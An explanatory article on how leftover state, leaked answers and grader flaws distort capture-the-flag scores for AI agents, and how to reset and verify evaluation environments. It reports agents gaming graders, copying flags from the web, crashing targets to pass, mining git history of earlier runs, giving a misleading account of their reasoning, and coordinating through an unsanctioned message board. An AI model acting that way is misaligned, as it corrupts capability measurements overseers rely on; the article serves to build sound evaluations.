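# Score validity in capture-the-flag evaluations of AI agents: leftover state, clean evidence and verified results

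## What a captured flag is taken to show

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer security exercise. Its author prepares a vulnerable program, file or server (the target) and puts a secret string (the flag) where only a successful attack should reach it. Whoever submits the flag gets credit for the challenge. Human teams have long competed in these challenges, which cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and the exploitation of running programs.

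In the last few years, evaluators have given the same challenges to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, read the output and choose the next command. The format suits automatic testing because a challenge that might take a person a day to solve can be marked instantly by a program that checks whether the submitted string matches the flag. An agent's score is roughly the share of challenges in which it captured the flag.

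A capture-the-flag score is valid only if the agent obtained each flag by its own actions, during the attempt being scored, in an environment that started clean. Computers keep files, running services, log entries and the results of earlier tests. Any of these can expose a flag to an agent that did nothing to earn it, or make a challenge impossible for an agent that could have solved it. An evaluator can't detect either problem from the score alone.

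### A challenge and a run

In a small invented challenge, a town library's website has one search box, and the site's code pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. This flaw, called SQL injection, lets a visitor who types a fragment of query code instead of a book title retrieve rows that the site was never meant to show. The database has two tables: the catalogue, which the site displays, and `staff_notes`, which no page of the site reads. The flag, `flag{overdue-since-1987}`, is in the only row of `staff_notes`. The challenge designer wants to test whether an agent can find and exploit the flaw.

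The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated machine with common security tools and network access to the library site. It also gets a copy of the site's source code, with a placeholder instead of the real flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which presents 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, describes a web challenge with the same arrangement, in which the agent's local files contain a dummy flag and only the server has the real one.

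One attempt by one agent at one challenge, from the start of the environment to the verdict, is a run. A piece of software, the harness, conducts it:

1. The harness resets the environment. It returns the sandbox, the library site, the database and the grader (the program that decides whether a run succeeded) to a defined starting state. For the database that means a full catalogue, one row in `staff_notes` and no trace of earlier visitors.
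2. The harness sends the agent a prompt with the goal, the address of the site and a list of the files in the sandbox.
3. The agent issues a command, the harness executes it and passes back the output, and the agent chooses its next command. The harness records all of this, in order, in a transcript.
4. The agent submits a string, or runs out of its allowance of steps, tokens or money.
5. The grader compares the string with the flag in its answer key and returns success or failure.
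6. The evaluator combines the verdicts of many runs into a score.

Evaluators usually repeat each challenge because the same agent may solve it on one run and fail on the next. For example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports success rates for recent models as averages over five runs.

Zhang and colleagues write the exchange of commands and outputs as a loop. At step $t$ the agent turns its memory $m_t$ into a response $r_t$ containing an action $a_t$; the harness executes the action on the environment, which moves from state $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ and yields an observation $o_t$; and the agent updates its memory:

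$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t), \qquad s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

Every observation depends on the actions taken so far and on $s_0$, the state in which the run began. A flag that appears in $o_t$ may have come from an attack, or it may already have been in $s_0$. Comparing strings alone cannot distinguish these cases. Cybench's evaluator also awards the point when the flag appears in an observation, before the agent has submitted anything, so a stray copy of the flag in a file listing would be enough to score.

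### From a matching string to a capability

A success verdict on the library challenge shows that the submitted string matches the stored flag. Readers infer from it that the agent can find and exploit an injection flaw. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most CTF evaluations make this inference without checking it, although the agent may instead have read an exposed flag, or recalled, looked up, guessed or simply asserted the flag.

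The step is sound if four things are true of the run.

- The environment started clean. Nothing persisted into it from an earlier run, or from the building of the challenge, that the evaluator did not intend. Such remains are leftover state. In the library challenge a text file in the sandbox, in which yesterday's agent noted the flag, would be leftover state.
- Only the intended capability leads to the flag. If the site's author left the database with a default password and a port open to the sandbox, an agent can log in and read `staff_notes` without touching the search box.
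- The grader reads evidence from this run. A grader that searches the web server's log for signs of an attack will find them if the log still contains the attack of an hour ago.
- The report uses this run's verdict. Suppose the harness crashes before writing one, and the script that compiles the results picks up last week's file for the same challenge. The published number then describes last week's agent. Such a file is a stale artifact, something produced before the run but read as though it came from it.

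A correct flag does not show how it was obtained. *AI in Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports on CTF submissions made with AI agents, some of which ended in a script that printed a flag already written into its text. Even when the earlier steps were reasonable, human judges could not tell whether the flag came from those steps or from a solution posted online. The study counts this pattern as invalid.

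### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the inference into two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity requires that the evaluation reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific items, including a rule that evaluators clear all earlier data and state before a new task begins.

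Each condition is an "if and only if" statement, so it can fail in two ways. The score can credit an agent with something it did not do (a false success) or deny it credit for something it did or could have done (a false failure). In the library challenge, leftover state can cause both kinds of failure in both conditions.

| | False success | False failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | An earlier run copied `staff_notes` into a folder that the web server publishes. The next agent opens the folder and reads the flag. | An earlier run deleted `staff_notes`. No agent, however skilled, can find the flag. |
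| Outcome validity fails | The grader reads a success file from an earlier run. The present agent submitted nothing. | The author rebuilt the database with a new flag, but the grader still has the old one. It rejects the correct answer. |

Zhu and colleagues found a failure of each kind in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known vulnerabilities in real web applications. Both failures inflated scores. For one class of database attack, the grader searched the database log for a command associated with the attack but didn't check that the database had executed it. Agents could pass by including the command anywhere in a query, which overstated their performance by 32.5%. This is a failure of outcome validity, because the log entry did not show that the attack had worked. Another challenge required the agent to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The agent's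 own machine was on the same network and could contact that server directly, so the agent could solve the task without the capability being tested. Success rates fell by 10% once the researchers closed this route.

False failures get less attention, probably because a score that is too low embarrasses nobody, but they are common. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) reviewed the 210 challenges in an older collection, NYU CTF Bench, and found 26 that needed modification, including nine with missing container files and five with incomplete challenge materials. An agent given a challenge without its server will fail regardless of its ability. The accurate label for such an attempt is a void run, meaning one in which the environment, the harness or the grader failed.

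Cybench includes a solution script for every challenge, which an automated process runs to confirm that the challenge can be built and solved. A probe also checks whether each server is responding. These checks show that a challenge can be solved, but not that the intended route is the only one. If the solution script captures the library flag through the search box, the flag may also be reachable through a forgotten backup. A successful check during development is also little evidence of the state of the database that an agent encounters three weeks later, after forty other runs.

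Evaluators can't rely on the total score to reveal wrong results. If leftover state lets five runs out of a hundred capture flags they would otherwise have missed, and makes five others miss flags they would otherwise have captured, the average is correct even though ten results are wrong.

These problems are often discussed as cheating. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's past evaluation transcripts for it. They found that agents succeeded by using flags or walkthroughs from the internet in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. In at least 4.80% of logs from an internal version of CVE-Bench, agents succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. They sort such cases into solution contamination, where the agent gets the answer improperly, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring.

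Finding a flag in leftover state may not be cheating. An agent that lists the contents of its own working folder and finds a flag there has done what any competent investigator would do. NIST's position, which covers this case, is that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution departed from the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. Telling the agent not to cheat therefore helps less than one might hope, because an agent that finds a flag this way has broken no instruction.

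### Answers met in the run and answers met in training

An agent may also have learned the flag in training. Suppose a player of the library challenge published a solution, and a developer later trained a model on web pages that included it. The model may then submit `flag{overdue-since-1987}` in a clean environment without sending any requests to the library site. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from retrieval during the evaluation, and an evaluator has to handle the two differently.

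*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five types of contamination, four of which occur through training. The training data may have contained the test item itself, the source material it was written from, the later event that settled its answer, or so many items of the same pattern that the model no longer needs the intended reasoning. The fifth type is an answer acquired during the run, from remains in the environment, from the open web, or by breaking out of the isolation around the test. The first four depend on the benchmark and the training data, so they can in principle be assessed once. The fifth depends on the individual run, so a benchmark's developer cannot certify on an evaluator's behalf that it did not happen. Using a new, secret challenge does not prevent it either. If the library challenge was finished yesterday, no model has trained on it,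 but the second run may still find what the first one left behind.

The evidence of contamination is firmer for acquired answers than for memorised solutions. Lee and colleagues report that agents solved 14.4% of the reused challenges in NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% of challenges in live competitions, which had no published solutions yet. Memorised solutions may well explain part of the gap, but so may a difference in difficulty, because the two sets contain different challenges. When the researchers gave an agent web search, its success rate on the reused challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Legitimate searching may account for some of the rise, but they also counted 71 cases of cheating in the logs, in 63 of which the agent copied the flag itself from an outside source.

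When an agent recalls a flag from training, the transcript tends to lack a command that displayed it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, describes an extreme case in which a model writes commands and imagined outputs in a single response, without using the environment, and produces a memorised flag. If the agent instead found a leftover flag, the transcript will usually show the command that displayed it, provided that the harness kept a full record.

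### Who acts on the score

Developers use CTF scores to decide how tightly to guard a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI cited a rise in CTF scores from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November and said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists a set of 63 CTF challenges among its tests for the High level. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, scored 96.7% on them. Each challenge accounts for about 1.6 percentage points, so the model fell about two challenges short of a perfect score, which could be due to broken servers as easily as hard problems.

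CTF scores are weaker evidence for the Critical level. That level concerns working attacks on hardened real-world systems, which a prepared challenge with a known flaw represents poorly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model at that level and says that OpenAI strengthened its protections accordingly.

Governments also look at CTF success rates. AISI runs a suite of 95 CTF tasks, according to The Decoder. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. AISI says it tracks the rate of progress to inform how governments prepare, but it calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact.

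For these readers, a false failure is more dangerous than a false success. It can leave a capable model below a threshold, with weaker safeguards than it needs, and lead a ministry to think it has more time than it does. False successes can lead to restrictions that hinder defenders, and they favour models that take shortcuts over models that do the task as set. They also distort comparisons between models. If leftover flags raise an older model's score from 60% to 75%, and its successor scores 78% on a clean test, the successor will appear to have improved by 3 points instead of 18.

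## How leftover state gets into a run and changes its score

Evaluators usually run the sandbox and the target in containers. A container is an isolated environment that starts from an image, a fixed template with the operating system, the tools and the challenge files. Anything an agent changes inside the container goes into a temporary layer on top of the image, and the harness deletes that layer along with the container. Starting a new container for every run removes much of what the last agent did. It doesn't correct mistakes in the image or remove anything left outside the container, such as files in a shared folder or rows in a database on another machine. A harness may also reuse one container for several runs to save time.

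The table shows where state can survive, with invented examples from the library challenge, whose flag is stored in a database table called `staff_notes`.

| Where state survives | What persists | How it can raise the score | How it can lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox files and shell history | Notes, scripts and the commands an agent typed | The next agent reads the flag, or the command that retrieved it | Old downloads fill the disk and tools stop working |
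| Mounted volumes | Folders that outlive the container | A saved copy of `staff_notes` is still there | An earlier agent overwrote a challenge file |
| Image layers and version history | Remains of building the challenge | The real flag is in a configuration file | The source code the agent receives no longer matches the site |
| Target's database and sessions | Rows, accounts and logins | An administrator account from an earlier attack still works | The table is gone, or an account is locked |
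| Running processes | Programs that an earlier run started or stopped | A back door is still open | The web server is down |
| Caches and device memory | Copies of earlier results | A cached page displays the flag | A cached error page hides a working site |
| The grader | Logs, counters and result files | An earlier success counts again | An old answer key rejects the new flag |
| Services shared by parallel runs | Files and traffic from other runs | Another agent has posted the answer | Another agent's traffic makes the site time out |

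### Files in the sandbox and on mounted volumes

An agent working on the library challenge writes scripts, saves pages and may note down the flag before submitting it. The shell, the program that accepts its commands, often records them in a history file. If the harness reuses the sandbox, the next agent may find these files as soon as it lists its working folder.

A leftover script can mislead an evaluator more than a leftover flag can. If an agent opens a text file and submits the flag inside it, that is easy to spot in the transcript. But when an agent finds and runs a finished attack script, the transcript contains a real attack on the site and a flag that came from the server, and the only problem is where the script came from. Even a list of failed attempts helps the next agent, which can avoid repeating them.

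A mounted volume is a folder outside the container that the container can use as its own, for example to hold large files or pass results to the harness. Deleting the container doesn't delete the volume or change its contents. If every run's container mounts the same volume, files left by one run are still there in the next. An engineer who sees in the harness code that each run gets a new container could easily miss this and conclude that every run starts clean.

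Leftover files can also date from before the first run. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a case from a benchmark in which agents repair vulnerable code. The security vendor Endor Labs runs the benchmark, and its prompt prohibited agents from recovering an existing fix. In a task on the Python library Mako, the workspace still contained a folder of installed packages that included a repaired copy of Mako. Claude Opus 4.8 opened that copy and wrote that it confirmed the model's earlier reasoning, but the transcript contained no earlier draft or hypothesis. The model then reproduced the repaired function character for character, including a comment. In an audit of its own leaderboard, Endor Labs attributed six of 182 confirmed cheating cases to leaks of this kind and 137 to recall from training.

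### Remains of the build

A container image consists of layers, one for each build step. If one step copies the real flag into the image and no later step deletes it, the file stays visible inside the container. Deleting it in a later step hides it there, but anyone who can open the image can still extract it from the earlier layer.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a leak of this sort in its own tests. Someone had accidentally included the solution string of a Cybench challenge in a task configuration file that was accessible from the environment, and agents discovered it. Zhu and colleagues had given Cybench full marks on task validity, including the items on keeping agents away from the correct answers and on flaws in the implementation. Both findings can be correct, because the leak may have come from CAISI's installation rather than the published benchmark.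 A benchmark's good marks therefore don't automatically apply to every copy of it.

A flag in the image is available to every run, so the results show no sudden improvement partway through a batch that might make an evaluator suspicious.

Deleted material can also survive in version control. Systems such as Git store successive versions of a project's files, so a flag that a developer removes from the current version may remain in the history. Agents can add to that history too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) mentions that in some internal evaluations Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history from previous trials (Anthropic's word for runs). Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks were affected or how large the advantage was. This is still the most direct report of the problem, because a developer saw its own model benefit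 from what earlier runs had left.

CAISI searched for something similar in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair old bugs in open-source software. Each project came with its history, including changes made after the bug. Claude Opus 4 looked at some of these later changes, but CAISI found no run in which it viewed the official fix for the bug it was working on.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more damaging case. The audit covered the records of 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks, using a language model to connect what the benchmark exposed, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the container held the corrected code and the hidden tests. The agent extracted a test file and ran it, then compared its own files with the corrected versions and confirmed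 that they matched byte for byte.

An exposed answer doesn't always change a score. In a task on joining database tables quickly, the build had left the expected number of matches and a checksum in a folder. An agent could have returned those values without joining the tables. Shao and colleagues audited an agent that wrote a genuine solution and never read the values. They recorded the exposure but did not call the score misleading.

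### The target after an attack

CTF evaluations are more prone to leftover state than most tests because the agent's task is to do things to the target that its owner would not allow. An agent breaking into the library site may change the database on the way to the flag by creating an administrator account, resetting a password or deleting a table, whereas an agent answering questions about a document leaves the document unchanged.

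Sessions, the server's records of which visitors have logged in, cause subtler problems. If the server recognises visitors by their network address and the harness gives every sandbox the same address, the second agent may start with the first agent's administrator login. The first agent's password guesses can also lock the account, so that the second agent can't log in even with the right password.

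Item T.4 of Zhu and colleagues' checklist requires benchmarks to clear earlier data and state. Nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed satisfied it. Cybench passed because it runs each task in containers and clears the state between runs, OSWorld because it uses virtual machines, and τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because it rebuilds its database. BIRD, in which agents translate questions into database queries, failed because it neither opened its database file in read-only mode nor restored it between runs. A query that changed the data could therefore affect every query after it.

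The nine-out-of-ten result is for T.4, which covers a narrower problem than leftover state as a whole. Remains of the build can instead fall under T.5, which covers whether agents are isolated from the correct answers. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, passed T.4 but failed T.5 because agents could reach the files that contained its tests. The marks also apply to a benchmark's design, so an evaluator who modifies the harness to save time can lose the protection without noticing.

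An attack is most likely to disrupt the target's running processes. Exploiting a memory error often crashes the program, and if nothing restarts it, the harness will record a failure for each later agent that needed it. Those runs should be void. An attack may also leave a program listening for commands on the target, and the next agent to scan the machine can use it to get in.

A server crash left over from an earlier run can raise or lower the next run's score, depending on what the grader checks. According to CAISI, the CVE-Bench grader continuously monitors the target for a specified effect, such as a new file or an unresponsive server. If an agent crashed the server and the harness didn't restart it, the next run would begin with the success condition already met, and an agent that did nothing could pass. In a challenge that requires a flag, the crashed server would guarantee failure.

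### Caches and device memory

A cache keeps a copy of an earlier result so the computer doesn't have to produce it again. Suppose a caching server stands in front of the library site, and the first agent's attack made the site return a page with the contents of `staff_notes`. The harness then restores the database, the website and the sandbox, but not the cache. When the next agent sends the same request, the caching server may answer with the stored page, whatever the database now contains.

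Copies can also survive in hardware. KernelBench asks agents to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). To check a kernel, the harness ran a reference version and then the agent's version in the same process. The reference version's results remained in GPU memory, so a kernel that read beyond its assigned memory could pick up the correct answer without computing it. Zhu and colleagues use this flaw, which they take from earlier work by Lange and others, to illustrate T.4. In their detailed assessment, however, KernelBench passes T.4, because the harness cleared its state between runs, and fails T.5. The answer leaked within a single evaluation, after the reference kernel finished and before the agent's began.

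A CTF harness may test a challenge just before handing it to the agent, so that a broken challenge isn't counted as the agent's failure. If the test runs the author's solution, it retrieves the real flag and may leave a copy in a log, a cache or a temporary file. Unless the harness resets the environment after the test, the agent could find that copy and be credited with a solve it didn't earn.

Shao and colleagues constructed a similar case from a timing test in MLS-Bench, a benchmark for machine-learning research. The harness ran the submitted routine three times to warm up, then measured its speed on the same inputs. A routine that stored its results during the warm-up could look them up during the measurement, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. The researchers built this example to test their audit, so it shows a weakness in the timing procedure but not how often agents use it. Storing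 results is normal programming practice, so a reviewer who saw only the code might approve of it. Changing the inputs between warm-up and measurement removes the advantage.

They found the same weakness in a sorting task that used one array for all five timed trials. The agent wrote a genuine sorting program and gained nothing from the reused array.

### State in the grader and in shared services

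A grader can accept an old log entry or result file as new, and it can also carry information from one part of an evaluation to the next. Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for agents, includes one based on CoreWars, a game in which small programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. According to Shao and colleagues, the intended task was to design one robust warrior. The evaluation matched it against each opponent for 100 rounds, and a small area of memory persisted between rounds. The agent noticed this and wrote a warrior that tried two stock strategies in the early rounds, counted which one won more often, and used that one for the rest of the match.

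Shao and colleagues consider the resulting score misleading because the warrior relied on a fixed opponent and on memory that persisted between rounds. They recommend varying the opponents and clearing the memory. One could object that adapting to an opponent is a legitimate skill, and that a warrior may use whatever the rules provide. Whether the memory counts as leftover state depends on whether the task's designer meant it to persist, which the designer should decide before anyone computes a score.

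A defective evaluation can lower scores too. In an image-model task, Shao and colleagues found that contradictory sections in the manifest, which lists the task's contents, could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

Resetting each environment before its run doesn't protect concurrent runs from one another. They may share a package server, a storage system, a network or even the target, so one run can change another's state after it has begun. For example, an agent may start with a clean copy of the library site, and then an agent in another sandbox may fill the disk they share. Anthropic lists exhausted resources, along with leftover files and cached data, as causes of failures unrelated to an agent's ability. Information can also pass between sandboxes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports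 that OpenAI agents communicated through a shared, unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title notes that the agents worked in separate sandboxes.

### How often it happens

These cases show that leftover state can change a score, but not how common the problem is. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often it happens in CTF evaluations.

The audit by Shao and colleagues comes closest, but it has no separate category for leftover state. Where the audit had complete coverage, they judged the scores of 352 runs misleading. In 303 of those, the agent had used a publicly available answer. Another 36 involved hidden files or settings, and six involved the evaluation procedure. Leftover state would fall mostly into the last two groups, but so would other faults, such as a badly designed scoring rule. None of the 15 benchmarks is a CTF benchmark. For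 five of them, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious, and they warn that the rates for those five do not describe the benchmarks as a whole.

Exploitable weaknesses may be much more common than actual exploitation. In AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, Shao and colleagues found 19 with weaknesses in hidden state or in the evaluation procedure, but several agents solved such tasks without exploiting them. A more capable or more persistent agent might exploit them.

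CAISI says that successful cheating appears relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but that its search may have missed some. It searched for agents that succeeded by unintended means. That search would not count an agent that failed because the previous one had crashed the server, so the available figures are an even poorer guide to lowered scores than to raised ones.

### Ten runs in one environment

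The size of the effect is easier to work out. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 20% on the library challenge, and the harness gives it ten successive runs in one environment without cleaning it. The first agent to succeed leaves the flag in a file, and every later agent finds the file and submits the flag. (The agent is the same each time, but it has no memory of its earlier runs.)

The first run succeeds with a probability of 20%. The second succeeds if either the first or the second agent can solve the challenge on its own, which has a probability of $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%. By the tenth run the probability has reached 89%. In general, with a true success rate $p$, run $k$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, and the expected success rate over $n$ runs is the average of these values:

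$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p)^k\right) = 1-\frac{(1-p)\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)}{np}$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $n = 10$ this gives 64%, more than three times the true rate.

The probability of at least one success in ten runs is still $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, as in a clean environment, because the file exists only after a genuine success and so can't produce the first one. Evaluators call this quantity pass@k, which Anthropic defines as the likelihood of at least one correct solution in $k$ attempts. An evaluator can therefore correctly report whether the agent ever solved the challenge in the ten runs, but the average success rate will be far too high. Using that average to calculate pass@k for fewer attempts also gives the wrong result. With a success rate of 64%, three independent attempts would appear to have a 95% chance of at least one success, when the correct figure is 49%.

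More runs make the average less accurate here, which is the opposite of their usual effect. The expected rate is 46% after five runs, 64% after ten and 96% after a hundred, because a longer series contains more runs after the first success.

The usual error bars fail as well. Two runs are independent if the result of one doesn't change the probability of the other. In the uncleaned environment, the second run has a 20% chance of success if the first failed and is certain to succeed if the first succeeded. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a success rate $\hat p$ over $n$ runs is

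$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The binomial formula for the standard error assumes that runs are independent. For an observed rate of 64% over ten runs, it gives a standard error of about 15 percentage points. If the evaluator repeated the whole batch many times, the observed rate would actually have a standard deviation of about 33 points, roughly what one would expect from batches of only two independent runs. A wider error bar would not correct the bias in the estimate.

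In one batch out of five, the first run succeeds and the agent scores ten out of ten. The formula then gives a standard error of zero. In a clean environment, ten successes would occur about once in ten million batches. An evaluator who sees the order of the verdicts, and not just the total, may notice the problem, because a few failures followed by only successes is an odd pattern for an agent that learns nothing between runs.

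Leftover damage lowers scores. Suppose that each run has a 10% chance of leaving the library server crashed for good, whether or not the agent captured the flag, and that no flags leak. The expected success rate falls from 20% to 13%. This time pass@10 falls too, from 89% to 69%, because the server can crash before the first success. These runs aren't independent either. One crash can cause several failures, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence that the agent is weak. Anthropic makes the same point about runs that fail because of one shared limitation, such as too little memory.

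Leftover state distorts comparisons between agents most when the agents take turns in the same environment. Suppose the agent with a 20% success rate completes its ten runs with the leaking file, and then a second agent, which can't solve the challenge on its own, does ten runs in the same environment. If the first agent ever succeeded, the second will succeed every time. The second agent's expected score is therefore 89%, against 64% for the first.

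## Resetting the environment and proving that it was reset

A reset has to cover everything that one run can change and a later run can read. In the library challenge, this means the agent's sandbox, the website with its database and page cache, the grader's logs and result files, and the network that connects them.

### From cleanup scripts to full rebuilds

The simplest way to reset an environment is to run a cleanup script, which deletes listed files and stops listed programs in a few seconds. It misses any accounts, files and programs that agents create during an attack and that the script's author didn't expect. The script may also rely on the damaged system, for example by using a delete command that an agent with administrator rights has replaced. Cleaning from outside the system can also be unsafe. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a test kit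 for coding agents, which other AI agents attacked to find its weaknesses. In an early version, the cleanup on the host machine followed links that an agent could have planted, so it could reach files outside the sandbox.

Restoring a database dump, a saved copy of every table, brings back a deleted `staff_notes` table and removes an attacker's rows. This takes seconds for a small database and minutes for a large one. It doesn't reset uploaded files, running programs, cached pages or sessions that the web server holds in memory.

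Resetting a database at the wrong moment can also corrupt a score. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports an example from τ-bench, the customer-service test. The grader works out the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution in it, but never restores the agent's version. The grader's own verdict is correct because it records the agent's version beforehand, and τ-bench's own runner is unaffected. Chen's harness, however, graded each run separately after the session ended, when the database already contained the reference solution.

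That harness recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 runs. When Chen repeated the recorded actions on clean databases, the rate fell to 65.5%. Each of the four agents' scores dropped by between 24 and 34 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third. Its original lead was small enough to have been due to chance, but it now trailed the new leader by 8.8 points, a statistically significant difference.

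Starting a new container from a fixed image replaces files and running programs, usually in seconds. Evaluators can do this for the website, the database and the grader as well as the sandbox. Nguyen's final version gives every job a new container and starts a batch only if eight recorded hashes still match. These hashes are short fingerprints computed from the contents of the image, the code, the settings and the model files. The kit completes about 250 runs an hour on one workstation, so new containers don't have to slow an evaluation much.

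Starting a new container does not fix faults in the image or in anything the host shares with the container. No attack on Nguyen's kit broke through the container's own barriers, but nine serious ones succeeded through shared parts, such as the model server and host programs that handled files the agent had written. All the affected versions had passed their scripted escape tests. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that configure software deployments, had a similar fault that new containers would not have fixed. In an early configuration, the agent's processes had access to the grader's Docker socket, through which a program can give commands to the container software itself.

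Containers also share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so restoring a snapshot of the machine undoes kernel changes too. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) put the agent's tools on one virtual machine and the target on another, with a private network between them. After each run they restore the agent's machine, which removes its shell history, temporary files and generated credentials, and they reset or reload the target. They chose virtual machines for stronger isolation and because many CTF challenges come as virtual machines.

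Virtual machines take more memory and disk space than containers and usually start more slowly. A snapshot preserves whatever was on the machine when someone took it, including that person's shell history. If the snapshot includes the machine's memory, restoring it may bring back an old clock setting and broken network connections. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't reset a grader that runs outside the virtual machine.

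A full rebuild recreates every image from source code and written instructions, which can take minutes or hours. It removes changes that have accumulated in the images and shows that the instructions still work, but it can't correct errors in them. If the instructions copy the real flag into the sandbox, every rebuild will do so too. A rebuild can also make runs less alike, because a package it downloads may have changed since the last build. *CVE-Bench v2.0* adopted package locks, files that fix the exact version of each package. It seems sensible to rebuild when a challenge changes, check the result once, and then start every run from an identical copy.

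The network also needs to be reset, which a harness can do by creating a private network for each run and deleting it afterwards, along with its firewall rules and name records. The harness should also give every run the same resources. Anthropic varied the available memory up to five times the baseline on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each. Scores rose with memory, though only by about 1.5 percentage points. The scores of two agents with identical files but different memory limits are therefore not quite comparable.

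### Comparing the environment with a baseline

A harness can verify a reset by comparing the environment with a recorded baseline. For the library challenge, the baseline would list every file and its hash, the running programs and open network ports, the user accounts and sessions, and the contents of each database table. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older desktop software, uses similar comparisons to grade them. In its patient-record tasks, it compares database snapshots from the start and end of a run and accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields. The same kind of comparison after a reset would show what had survived.

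Some differences are harmless, such as process numbers and the times in log files. The evaluator should list these exceptions in advance and keep them narrow. An exception for the whole log folder, for example, would hide an earlier attack recorded in the web server's log. Taking the inventory from outside the machine is also safer, since an agent with administrator rights may have altered the programs that list files and processes.

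Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, apply the idea to personal assistants that work with real calendars, email and notes. An AI system writes each task along with instructions for building its environment. A separate AI checker then builds the environment twice from a clean state and compares snapshots of the two results. The snapshot methods differ in how much they would notice:

| State | What the snapshot records | A difference it could miss |
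|---|---|---|
| Files | Hashes of paths and contents in the task's folder | A file elsewhere on the computer |
| Calendar | A hash of events in the next 30 days | An event two months away |
| Reminders | Names | A changed due date |
| Notes | Titles | Changed text under the same title |
| Email | Numbers of messages by label or status | One message exchanged for another |

Another weakness of the calendar method is that each snapshot covers 30 days starting on the day it is taken, so snapshots from different days can differ even if nobody has changed the calendar.

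The checker combines reproducibility and three other properties into a score out of 100, and accepts tasks that score above 80. In principle, a task whose two builds match poorly could still pass by doing well on the other properties. However, people then audited the 46 accepted tasks, with reproducibility among their criteria, and removed six.

Before every run, Liang and colleagues reset and rebuild the environment and start a new agent with no memory of earlier sessions. They count a run as valid only if the harness rebuilt the environment correctly and the evaluation finished. A small experiment on four tasks suggests that starting without old memory matters. They moved key requirements from the task description into the agent's persistent memory, and the average score fell from 67.3 to 33.8 when they added plausible but false entries.

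They also run the tasks one at a time, so that two tasks can't alter the same calendar. This protection is simple but slow. The average times they report for 11 models on 40 tasks add up to about 65 hours of agent time. Building and checking each accepted task also cost $35 to $40.

Two builds can match without being clean. If the build instructions leave the flag in a readable file, both builds will contain it, and comparing them will not reveal the leak.

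### Readiness, markers and run order

A correctly reset target may still be starting when the agent sends its first request. CVE-Bench had a race condition of this kind. The web application and the grading program, called the evaluator, started separately, and the result could depend on which was ready first. A slow start might look like a successful attack, because CVE-Bench counts some attacks as successful when the server stops responding. Version 2.0 removed the race and introduced more conservative time limits and retry counts.

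The harness should therefore run a readiness check and wait until every part works. An open network port is weak evidence of this, since a web server can accept connections before its database is available. For the library site, the harness could search for a known book and separately confirm that `staff_notes` has one row and that the grader responds. If the check doesn't pass within a set time, the run is void.

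Whether a service failure reflects on the agent depends on who built the service. *FDE-Bench* traced 110 of its 313 unresolved runs to services that failed at the readiness stage. Setting up the service was the agent's job, so those failures counted against the agent. In a CTF evaluation, the harness builds the target, so a readiness failure before the agent starts is not evidence about the agent.

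Planted markers test a reset directly. During a run, the harness writes a different harmless random string to each place where state might survive, such as the sandbox, a mounted volume, the database, the page cache and the grader's log. After the reset, it searches for all of the strings, and any that turn up show the evaluator where the reset failed. The harness can also test whether parallel runs are separate by planting a marker in one and searching for it from another. Finding no markers is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search covers only the places that someone thought of.

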